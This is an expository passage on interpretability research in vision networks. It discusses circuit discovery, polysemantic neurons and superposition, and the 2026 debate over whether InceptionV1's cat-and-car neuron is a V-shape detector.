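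If a neuron responds to either a left-facing or a right-facing head, repeated searches and the diversity term can sometimes produce images of both. These images don't show whether the neuron treats the two as separate cases or adds up loose parts. To find out, the researcher also has to test images in which both heads appear.

Weights define a neuron's output for every possible input, but they don't show which inputs actually occur. If vertical and horizontal edges never appeared together in photographs, f_either and a neuron for "exactly one edge" would give the same output on every photograph despite their different weights. A large weight from a neuron that rarely fires may also matter less than a small weight from one that fires constantly. Circuit studies therefore need activations on real photographs as well as weights.

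### Finding circuits automatically

Reading weights by hand is slow. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons and that he and his colleagues understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Their coverage was roughly 80% in the early layers. He also said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) concludes that manual analysis is impractical for large models, and notes that researchers have done much less circuit-finding in vision models than in language models.

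In vision, most automated methods search for the neurons or channels that matter to a concept. Rajaram and colleagues' 2024 method starts from a few example images and finds a subnetwork for the concept the images share. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), targeted edits to such subnetworks could change the network's predictions and make it more robust. *Granular Concept Circuits* argues that a single circuit per set of examples merges everything the examples have in common, and proposes finding a separate circuit for each finer concept.

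Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for connections instead of neurons in vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and process them with blocks of ordinary neurons and with attention heads, which move information between patches. Each of these components adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. A connection, or edge, is one component's contribution to the input of another.

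Their method, Vi-CD, needs two versions of each photograph, the original x and a copy x̃ in which a program has erased the object and filled the gap with plausible background. The input to component v is then

in(v) = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃) ]

where rᵤ is the output of an earlier component u, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge from u to v and 0 if it does not. Vi-CD goes through the edges one by one, switches each from 1 to 0, and leaves it at 0 if the network's score for the class hardly changes. The remaining edges are the circuit. Background scenery contributes little to the result, because it is nearly the same in both versions of the photograph.

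In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class. The simplified graph of the model's 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, has about 2,000 edges, so such a circuit has fewer than about 200. The best competing method, adapted from language models, needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Circuits for related classes shared more edges than circuits for unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for one breed of corgi had more edges in common with the circuit for another breed than with the circuit for a revolver.

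The accuracy figure covers only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that favoured its class whatever the image contained would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by combining the circuits of two classes into a working classifier for the two.

They also used circuits to change CLIP's behaviour. CLIP can misidentify an object if someone adds a misleading word to the photograph. The researchers found the circuits that carry the effect of such words and weakened the relevant part of the activations there.

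| Added text | Photographs given the label in the text: before → after | Accuracy on photographs without added text: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel-style | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the method locates something specific. The seven-point drop in the last row shows that the intervention sometimes has side effects.

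Vi-CD provides a different kind of knowledge from the curve circuit. Its edges connect whole attention heads or blocks, each of which can do many things. The method identifies the route by which information about a class travels but doesn't explain what any component on that route computes, so nobody could write a corgi detector by hand from a list of 200 edges. Żukowska and colleagues propose combining edges with an analysis of the individual neurons as a next step.

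The circuits are also not unique. Different samples of photographs of the same class gave circuits that shared 60% to 80% of their combined edges. Redundancy in the network could explain this, as the neuron f_either shows. With V = H = 1, its output is 1.5. If the program removes V first, the output is still 0.5, so the neuron continues to fire and the program discards V. Removing H would now silence the neuron, so the program keeps it. If the program starts with H instead, it discards H and keeps V. Each circuit is sufficient, but neither shows that the network has two ways of reaching the same result. In 2026, Anani and colleagues addressed a related problem with a method that guarantees that a neuron's place in a circuit survives limited changes to the set of example images. However, a stable circuit can still leave out a redundant part.

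Vi-CD has to test each edge at least once, which takes a lot of computation for the largest models. Researchers who read weights by hand usually look at the largest ones and ignore a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in that tail.

Weights are also harder to interpret when neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, as Olah and colleagues point out, and nobody can interpret them individually. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* uses sparse autoencoders to get around such neurons. After months of work on neurons and circuits in image and language models, Nick Cammarata, who had studied the curve detectors, argued in October 2026 that the problem is much smaller than researchers had thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, in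 *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the work a solid contribution but doubts that it means interpretability is close to solved. If Cammarata is right, researchers could read the weights of much larger networks the way they read the curve circuit.

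## Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things

To interpret a circuit's weights, you have to know what each neuron in it responds to, but the pictures of some neurons suggest that they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous is neuron 55 in mixed4e, the third-last Inception module of InceptionV1. Its pictures show both cats and cars, and for years researchers used it as their main example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread it.

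### Cats, foxes and cars

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed a batch of pictures for one neuron, made using a diversity term. Some looked like cat faces, some like fox faces, and some like car bodies. Other neurons in the article also had varied pictures, but with one idea behind them, as with the neuron that responds to several kinds of ball. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw only a strange mixture of ideas in this neuron's pictures, and took this as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

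In 2020 Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. Their list of what the neuron mixed4e 55 responds to had cat legs in place of foxes. They considered whether the neuron might respond to something that cats and cars have in common, but rejected the idea because they saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts in the pictures, and no subtle shared property.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, not merely to images that look different. The dog-head detector in mixed4c responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which look quite different, but Olah and colleagues count it as a single feature with several facets because all the cases are dog heads. The classification therefore depends on whether a person can think of something the cases share, so someone who had never seen a dog might misclassify the dog-head detector.

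### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, and superposition is one explanation for it. People often use the two terms interchangeably. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes them and describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic.

One of these needs no shortage of neurons at all. Take two neurons that both output 1 when nothing of interest is in the image. Feature A raises both outputs by 0.5. Feature B raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. The first neuron now goes up for both A and B, so a researcher who looked at its photographs would call it polysemantic. But a neuron in the next layer can compute

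n₁ + n₂ − 2

which is 1 when A is present and 0 when only B is, and another can compute n₁ − n₂, which does the same for B. Both answers stay correct when A and B appear together. There are two neurons and two features, and nothing interferes with anything else. The features simply lie at an angle to the neurons.

Another explanation is that a network represents some features non-linearly, for example by using different ranges of one neuron's output for different features. The last is that a network doesn't build its representations from a fixed list of features.

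Cammarata, as quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that a neuron may look polysemantic because the tools for examining it are poor, because the explanations people derive from those tools are poor, or because the network learned badly. He thinks that people who call a neuron polysemantic are often describing their own understanding more than the neuron, since the term means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

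### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is a more specific and more worrying idea. Suppose that a layer has two neurons but that three features are useful to the network. It could give them these directions, where the two numbers are the outputs of the two neurons when that feature alone is present:

A = (1, 0)  B = (0, 1)  C = (0.71, 0.71)

Neuron 1 outputs 1 for A and 0.71 for C, so it has two meanings, and so does neuron 2. Neurons in the next layer can still recover all three features:

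a = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

b = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

c = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

| Features present | n₁ | n₂ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| A and C | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works as long as the features appear one at a time. When A and C appear together, the right detectors fire, but c is more than three times as high as for C alone. The scheme fails when A and B appear together, because the outputs (1, 1) point in exactly the direction of C. Detector c fires at 1, over twice its response to C itself, while a and b are silent. The next layer therefore detects C, which is not in the image, and misses A and B.

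How much this matters depends on how often A and B occur together. Suppose each feature occurs independently in a share p of all photographs. False alarms for C come from photographs that contain A and B but not C, a share of p²(1 − p), while genuine cases have a share of p. The ratio is

p(1 − p)

With p = 1%, there is about one false alarm for every 100 photographs that really contain C, compared with 21 when p = 30%. Packing a third feature into two neurons therefore causes few false alarms when features are rare and many when they are common. Features that never appear together can share neurons with almost no errors. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example in which two neurons represent five concepts, and "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple".

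In a plane, a third direction has to overlap heavily with the other two. By contrast, the layer mixed4e has 832 neurons, so at most 832 directions in it can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√832, or 0.035, compared with 0.71 between A and C. One overlap this small does hardly any harm, but many of them add up when many features are present at once.

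Under superposition, which features share a neuron depends on little more than which ones happen not to interfere with each other, and the network could have combined them in many other ways that worked almost as well. The combination of cats and cars in mixed4e 55 would then have no meaning for even a good picture of the neuron to reveal.

### A car feature among dog neurons

Besides mixed4e 55, Olah and colleagues described a circuit that also seemed to show superposition. It starts with neuron 447 in mixed4c, the car detector with windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. They expected to find another car detector in the next layer, mixed4d, but neuron 447's strongest connections led to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

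To them, the mixing looked in some sense deliberate, because the network had a clean car detector and then mixed the car feature with others. If it had never separated cars from dogs, the mixed neurons might have been an accident of how it processes images. They suggested that spreading the car feature over existing neurons would free a neuron for something else, and that later layers could still recover the dog features as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph. This condition is plausible because ImageNet photographs have one main subject each.

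In the small example above, A and B would be two dog features and C would be the car. The argument covers the car activating the neurons for A and B, but it leaves out the other half of the scheme. The network also needs a neuron like c, which takes positive input from both dog neurons and has a bias negative enough that neither can make it fire alone. Without such a neuron, the dog neurons still respond to cars, but the network has not stored the car in that combination in any useful sense.

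According to Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, this second half does not exist. He writes that nothing reads the combination, and he now regards the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition. He adds that he never saw another example of its kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

This seriously weakens the 2020 argument, and other people can check it. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, so all information about cars reaches mixed4e through mixed4d. If no neuron in mixed4e uses the supposed combination, the information has to travel through other mixed4d neurons, or through the dog neurons one at a time. A program could rank all 832 neurons of mixed4e by how strongly the car's pattern over the dog neurons drives them, then test whether the top ones stay inactive when only one dog neuron fires. Proving that nothing reads a combination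 is harder than finding one neuron that does, because a later layer could also collect the pieces gradually over several steps. Still, the 2020 argument used the circuit as positive evidence for superposition in this network, and the circuit doesn't provide that evidence if no neuron reads the combination.

### A V shape

Cammarata reinterpreted mixed4e 55 after looking again at a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times. According to the essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing the images might have in common, and the answer then seemed obvious to him: "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron."

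Cat and fox faces both narrow from the ears to the chin, which would explain why foxes were in the 2017 pictures. The front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point. This interpretation also covers images unrelated to animals or cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face.

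The flames and pool tables are better evidence for the "V shape" explanation than the cats. Olah and colleagues had already listed cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and a list always covers the cases used to write it. Nobody would have added pool tables to that list, but the V-shape explanation correctly predicts them. The dobermann is harder to explain, because its head is also a long wedge, at least from some angles. Perhaps the neuron needs a wider V, or the upright ears of a cat. If so, "V shape" is only an approximate label.

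Cat legs, from the 2020 list, are also less obvious. Two legs can form an upright or upside-down V, but so can many other things.

Cammarata thinks the neuron belongs to a large group. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. He suggests looking for such neurons by trying to describe them without groups of nouns. For example, a neuron might be described as detecting "something that narrows towards the bottom" instead of "cats and cars". Someone who thinks of neurons as object detectors is unlikely to arrive at that description, because it describes a shape.

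Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These things seem unrelated, but Italy manufactures or grows all of them. That alone doesn't show that the neuron detects Italian products, because people can find something in common in almost any short list if they think about it for long enough. The Italian hypothesis becomes convincing only when the neuron also responds to Italian marble, which was not on the list, and does not respond to a sports car made in Germany.

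Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, two weeks after publishing it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revised version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

The revision weakens the claim. A pure V detector responds to a cat only because the cat is V-shaped, so a V drawn on white paper should activate it and a cat curled into a ball should not. A neuron that detects cats and cars *because* they share a V could also respond to whiskers and headlights, and respond only weakly to the drawing. This second version is easier to reconcile with the optimized pictures, which contain eyes, whiskers and fur that a V detector wouldn't need. The optimization adds whatever raises the activation, so those details probably raise it a little, although *Feature Visualization*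 warns that the diversity term can also add stray eyes. But this version is also closer to what Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020. Both sides now agree that the neuron responds to cats and to cars, but they still disagree about whether it is a coincidence that one neuron does both.

### Recursive generalization

If a neuron's response to both cats and cars is not a coincidence, something in training must have caused it. Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to respond to one thing and, as training continues, starts to respond to something closely related, then to something related to that. Each step makes sense, but two things the neuron ends up responding to may have no visible connection. In his example from a language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

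Cammarata and others had already described this idea in a short part of a 2021 paper on neurons in CLIP, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. He reports that they came to respond to closely related things, in ways that made sense, and did not pick up arbitrary extra meanings.

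Recursive generalization is nearly the opposite of superposition, because it groups similar things rather than dissimilar ones. Cammarata helped propose both. Superposition became the standard explanation, so many researchers trained sparse autoencoders to untangle a layer's activations before studying them. If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, much of this untangling was unnecessary, at least in InceptionV1.

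If any association counts as a related step, recursive generalization could explain every neuron, because a chain of associations can connect any two things. But it also predicts that during training, a neuron's new responses appear close to its existing ones, as measured by the activations of earlier layers, whereas superposition allows a new response to appear anywhere that causes little interference. Someone with copies of the network saved throughout training could measure where new responses appear for all 832 neurons in mixed4e, without judging by eye whether a car resembles a cat.

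### InceptionV1 with the same size and a better design

The strongest evidence against superposition in Cammarata's essay comes from a retrained version of InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has now trained a version with the same number of neurons, on the same photographs, but with design improvements that later researchers introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret, and the rest of the network is broadly readable too.

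The new design did not fix the shortage of neurons, so if the shortage had caused neurons to respond to seemingly unrelated things, they should have kept doing so. In the control copies, which were retrained with the original design, neurons in the deep layers still responded this way, so the new design made the difference and not some other detail of the retraining.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a network combines unrelated features in one neuron when it has too few neurons, the smallest networks should have the most mixed neurons. He found broadly interpretable neurons at every size. In a small network, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons cover particular kinds. The small network's car neuron is broader, but it is not polysemantic.

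One reason not to generalize too far from this result is that he measured it in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. That layer has 1,024 neurons and feeds 1,000 labels, so there is room for about one neuron per label, and the labels are categories that people already have words for. The middle layers have to represent everything useful for telling the labels apart, and they have fewer neurons, so if superposition occurs, it is more likely to be there.

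Whether a neuron is easy to interpret also depends on who is judging. The people who had studied the original network most closely found its last layer nearly unreadable. But when Borowski and colleagues asked participants to pick which of two photographs would activate a neuron more, they did only slightly worse on that layer than on most others. A neuron can be easy to predict on extreme photographs and hard to describe, or the reverse, so a jump from almost none to 99% at least partly measures the researchers' descriptions.

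Even a layer with readable neurons can have superposition. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 responds to A at 1 and to C at 0.71. If A occurs 100 times as often as C, about 99% of the photographs that activate neuron 1 contain A, including all of those that activate it most strongly. A careful researcher would call neuron 1 a detector for A alone and be almost right, even though the layer represents three features with two neurons. To find C, the researcher would have to look at both neurons at once, or at weaker activations than most people check.

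A retrained network with clean neurons shows that messy neurons were avoidable, but it does not show that mixed4e 55, or any other specific messy neuron in the old network, has a hidden theme.

### Objections from other researchers

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Of the objections raised, this one applies most directly to the vision results. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

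Cammarata's complaint about the definition is hard to dismiss. He writes that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network puts similar things together. He may well be right about the network, but his approach counts as clean a neuron that Olah and colleagues would have called polysemantic in 2020. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from a change in the standard. The measurement across network sizes is less affected because it applies the same standard to every network.

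Nanda also worries that descriptions of single neurons may be incomplete. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects plays some part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but as with A, B and C, someone can describe each of two neurons correctly and still not know that their joint firing represents something else in the next layer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

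Other critics objected more to the hopes people attached to the vision results than to the results themselves. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and said the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, and objected that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure may be right, but it concerns models thousands of times larger than InceptionV1 and has no bearing on what mixed4e 55 detects.

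The V shape, as Cammarata first presented it, can fairly be called a "hunch", and he himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. Head Topics reports that he told MIT Technology Review the pattern took him about five seconds to see, after thousands of hours of studying the network. The word doesn't fit the retraining experiments, which other researchers can repeat and which could have come out differently. Mowshowitz finds that much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability research, while researchers in the field were more measured.

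### What would decide between the readings

In 2020 Olah and colleagues used these pictures as evidence that the neuron does *not* respond to something cats and cars share. In 2026 one of them saw a shared shape in the same material. The pictures had not changed since 2017. The network's weights are the same, and rerunning the 2017 method gives the same kinds of cats and cars.

Optimization prevents some mistakes about what a neuron detects, because it removes scenery that doesn't cause the neuron to fire. But the pixels that form a cat's face also form a pair of pointed ears, a symmetrical outline and a V. Optimization shows that these pixels raise the activation, but not which description of them is right, so someone who expects neurons to detect objects is likely to conclude that this one detects cats.

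Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that their seven arguments about curve detectors would also work for other features. For the neuron mixed4e 55, they relied mainly on two, the feature visualizations and the photographs that activate the neuron. The remaining tests would distinguish between three possibilities. The neuron may detect only V shapes. It may have learned to detect cats and cars because they share a V shape, which is closer to the revised essay's interpretation. Or it may detect cats and cars for no common reason.

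| Test | Detects any V | Cats and cars, linked by a V | Unrelated mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawing of a V, with no object | Strong response | Weak to moderate | None, or no more than for other drawings |
| Curled-up cat, or car seen from the side | Weak | Moderate | Strong, if the usual parts are visible |
| V-shaped objects of other kinds | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Earlier neurons that drive the response to cats and to cars | Mostly the same ones | Partly the same | Mostly different ones |
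| Same design, trained from new random weights | A similar neuron appears | Cats and cars often share a neuron | Cats and cars rarely share one |

Drawings are the easiest test, and the curve detectors responded strongly to them. A drawn V can vary in angle, line thickness and whether it is filled in, and it can be rotated gradually. If the network has a family of pose neurons, rotating the V should lower the response of mixed4e 55 and raise that of another neuron in the family. That result would be hard to explain if mixed4e 55 responded to whiskers.

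Photographs need more care because V shapes are common in them, for example in collars, roofs, tree forks, open books and bent elbows. Suppose that 20% of photographs contain a clear V and that the neuron fires strongly on 1% of them. Even if all of those contain a V, the overlap between "V" and the neuron's strong activations is only 1/20, or 0.05, barely above the threshold that Network Dissection uses to call a channel a detector. "V shape" would fit every top photograph and still be far too broad, like the description "animal" for a neuron that detects dogs. The reports of pool tables and flames help Cammarata's case only if those images activate the neuron about as strongly as cats do, and if most other V shapes do so too.

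A fair version of this test would repeat the blind sorting Cammarata did for neuron 379 in *Curve Detectors*, but with the labels V, cat and car. If the activation depends on the V and does not rise further when a cat is present, the neuron detects V shapes. If cats without a V activate it more than V shapes without a cat, the 2020 description was better. It would also help if someone other than Cammarata did the labelling, since he had trouble with afterimages when he sorted curves, and V shapes are at least as easy to imagine.

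Examining the weights would give better evidence than photographs of whether mixed4e 55 detects a V or a mixture of features. For a photograph of a cat and one of a car, a program can multiply each mixed4d activation by its weight to mixed4e 55 and list the neurons that contribute most. If the neuron detects a V, much of its input should come from the same earlier neurons in both cases, perhaps ones that respond to slanted outlines, with positive weights arranged along two converging lines. If it detects a mixture, its input for cats should come from detectors of eyes, whiskers and fur, and its input for cars from detectors of windscreens and headlights. Deleting the first group would then remove the response to cats but not the response to cars.

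Retraining would show whether this kind of network tends to pair cats and cars or whether the pairing is peculiar to one trained copy. Cammarata already has many retrained networks, so the test would mostly involve searching them. Finding one more neuron that combines cats and cars would prove little, but if the pairing recurred in most of the copies with the original design, it would be hard to argue that it was random.

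## Combinations of neurons within a layer

Two neurons firing together can represent something that neither represents alone, as in Neel Nanda's example of neurons for pointed objects and for socks. Researchers describe such combinations geometrically and can make pictures of them with the same method they use for single neurons.

### Activation space

At one position in the image, the 832 neurons of mixed4e output 832 numbers. This list is a vector, a point in a space with 832 axes, one for each neuron. *Feature Visualization* uses the name activation space for the set of all possible lists. Each neuron is an axis of this space, and a weighted combination of neurons is a direction in it. To measure how strongly an image activates a direction v, a program takes the dot product of v with the activations a:

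v · a = Σ vᵢaᵢ

If v is 1 for neuron 55 and 0 for every other neuron, the result is the activation of neuron 55. If v is 0.71 for two neurons and 0 for the rest, the result is high when either neuron fires strongly or both fire moderately.

To visualize a direction, the computer replaces the single activation in the objective with this sum:

x* = arg max [ v · a(x) − λR(x) ]

The gradient is the sum of the neurons' gradients, weighted by v, so nothing else has to change. The method can therefore produce a picture for any direction, whether or not the network uses that direction.

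Activations can have a high dot product with v without pointing along v. With v = (0.71, 0.71), activations of (10, 0) give 7.1 and activations of (4, 4) give only 5.7, so the search may end at an image that activates one neuron very strongly and the other not at all. One remedy is to multiply the dot product by the cosine of the angle between a and v. The scores become 5.0 and 5.7, so the image that activates both neurons scores higher.

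A direction also doesn't specify how large the activations along it are. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises this as a problem for treating directions as the basic units of a network, because scaling a layer's activations up or down can switch later neurons on or off. In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, feature C at full strength gives activations of (0.71, 0.71), and the detector c = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1) outputs 0.41. At half strength the direction is the same, but c outputs 0.

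### Adding one neuron to another

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried some simple combinations in 2017. For example, when they added a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, the optimized picture was a black-and-white mosaic. They compared this to adding and subtracting word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, to combine their meanings.

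This shows that one image can activate both neurons, but it is weaker evidence about how the network uses the pair. Other neurons might also have given a less clear result. When the objective covers a whole channel, the search can raise the sum by putting one neuron's pattern on the left of the image and the other's on the right, so that no position contains the combination.

They also made series of pictures that change gradually from one neuron to another. With t running from 0 to 1, each picture maximizes

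(1 − t) a₁(x) + t a₂(x)

To make the series look better, the method adds a small term that encourages the pictures to have similar activations in lower layers, and it lets the pictures share some of their adjustable numbers so that objects line up. The smooth transition is therefore partly built into the method and does not prove that the network represents a continuous range between the two neurons.

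*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that almost nothing was known about how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. Testing pairs of neurons would not get far, because the 832 neurons of mixed4e form 345,696 pairs and hundreds of directions interact at once.

### Whether the axes are special

If every direction has a picture, there has to be some reason to look at the axes first. In 2013 there seemed to be none. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that the network had not seen in training and found those with the highest activation for a single neuron. They then chose a random direction v and found the images with the highest dot product:

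x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩

where φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron. One neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke at the lower part of a digit, for example, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

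Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, about ten at a time, and gave no score. Digits also make it easy to find a shared feature. Most rows of images, for neurons and for random directions alike, consist largely of one or two digits, and any ten images of the digit 2 share a loop or a stroke that someone can name. The researchers themselves point out that this kind of inspection does not explain a network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs.

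Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same claim with a count. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognize places, such as kitchens and coasts. The layer has 256 channels. They drew a random rotation Q of its activation space and replaced the activations a with

r = Qa

Each of the 256 new numbers is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude. The rotation destroys no information. A later layer could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q, and the network would then give the same outputs as before. If all directions were equally interpretable, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original.

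A full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector by 80%, using the method's usual overlap threshold of 0.04. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, with fewer detectors as the rotation increased. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. For most concepts, the best single neuron also matched better than the best rotated combination.

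A rotation puts the features at an angle to the neurons, so the neurons look polysemantic even though no information is lost. The neuron axes are probably special because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a network stored features A and B at 45 degrees to its neurons, with n₁ = 0.71(A + B) and n₂ = 0.71(A − B).

| Features present | n₁ | n₂ before the ReLU | n₂ after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
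| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

After the ReLU, the activations for A and B together are exactly twice those for B alone, so later layers cannot distinguish the pair from a strong B. Storing A and B on separate axes avoids the problem. This reason for features to line up with neurons would not apply in a layer without a ReLU or similar step.

The experiment covers only a late layer, and the labels it relies on are worse at describing early ones. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the program's labels fitted the neurons that people found interpretable. The labels fitted 71% of these neurons in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where often none of the available colour and texture labels matched well. The rotation result is therefore weak evidence about edge detectors, and their weights are better evidence.

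The other, more important limit is that a random rotation compares neurons only with random directions. Neurons could be more interpretable than those but less interpretable than some carefully chosen direction. This fits what Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported in 2017. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did, and they had to hand-pick the random directions shown in their article.

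### How many neurons a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single neuron for a concept with the best weighted combination. They used the same labelled images as Network Dissection, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For a concept such as "wood", a program marks the positions where each neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then learns a weight for each neuron, and labels a position as wood if the weights of the neurons marked there add up to more than zero:

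Σ wₖ [aₖ > Tₖ] > 0

Here Tₖ is neuron k's cut-off, and the bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds it and 0 elsewhere. Choosing one neuron is the special case in which all the other weights are 0. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights for 682 concepts on one subset of the images and measured the overlap with people's labels on another. A second task, with 1,189 concepts, required only predicting whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

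On average, combinations did better in both tasks, and for some concepts the gain was large even in the first layer. To find out how many neurons mattered, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the neurons with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. The table gives the number of neurons, out of the 256 in the last convolutional layer, that produced the highest overlap.

| Kind of concept | Neurons at the peak |
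|---|---|
| Materials | 8 |
| Parts of objects | 8 |
| Objects | 16 |
| Colours | 128 |

The experiments tested only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on neurons, so these figures are rough. To detect whether a concept was present, scenes needed about 15 neurons, and performance on most other kinds of concept had stopped improving by 50. Later work has adopted the figure for objects. For instance, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-neuron version of the method as one of its baselines.

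The number for colours probably reflects the cut-off more than the network. The labels give every pixel one of 11 colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of all pixels on average. A single neuron marks only 0.5% of positions. Even if all those positions had the right colour, the overlap would be at most 0.5/9, or about 0.055, and a program needs at least 18 such neurons to cover the whole colour. Fong and Vedaldi's gains of up to four times over a single neuron were also for colours.

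The result for objects and materials has two possible interpretations. Fong and Vedaldi take it to show that a network usually spreads a concept over several neurons, and they also found that one neuron often helps to represent several concepts. Alternatively, each of the eight neurons might have a narrow meaning, such as floorboards, bark or polished furniture, and "wood" might be a broader category that people use. Every neuron would then be easy to interpret, but no single neuron would score well for "wood". A learned weight can also be high because the neuron detects something that often appears with the concept, as grass does with cows, so a good combination is not necessarily one that the network itself uses.

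These results are more compatible than the disagreement over them suggests. Single neurons match human concepts better than random directions do, and fitted combinations of neurons match them better than single neurons do. But fitting a combination requires labels, so it can only find concepts that people thought to label.

### Directions found without labels

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for better directions in activation space without using labels. They recorded the activations of the 256 channels in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then used K-means to sort the images into a chosen number of groups with similar activations, and the centre of each group gave a direction.

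To score a direction, they took the five images that activate it most and averaged the visual similarity between them, as measured by a program trained to compare images. They checked the program against people's answers from the 2023 study of nine networks. It agreed with people moderately well in early layers, with a score of up to 0.71 where chance is 0.5, so they used only an early layer.

The K-means directions scored higher than both the neurons and the directions from four other methods, including a simple sparse autoencoder. They also did better in an automatic version of the task with two photographs, even when the photographs came from the middle of the activation range. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour.

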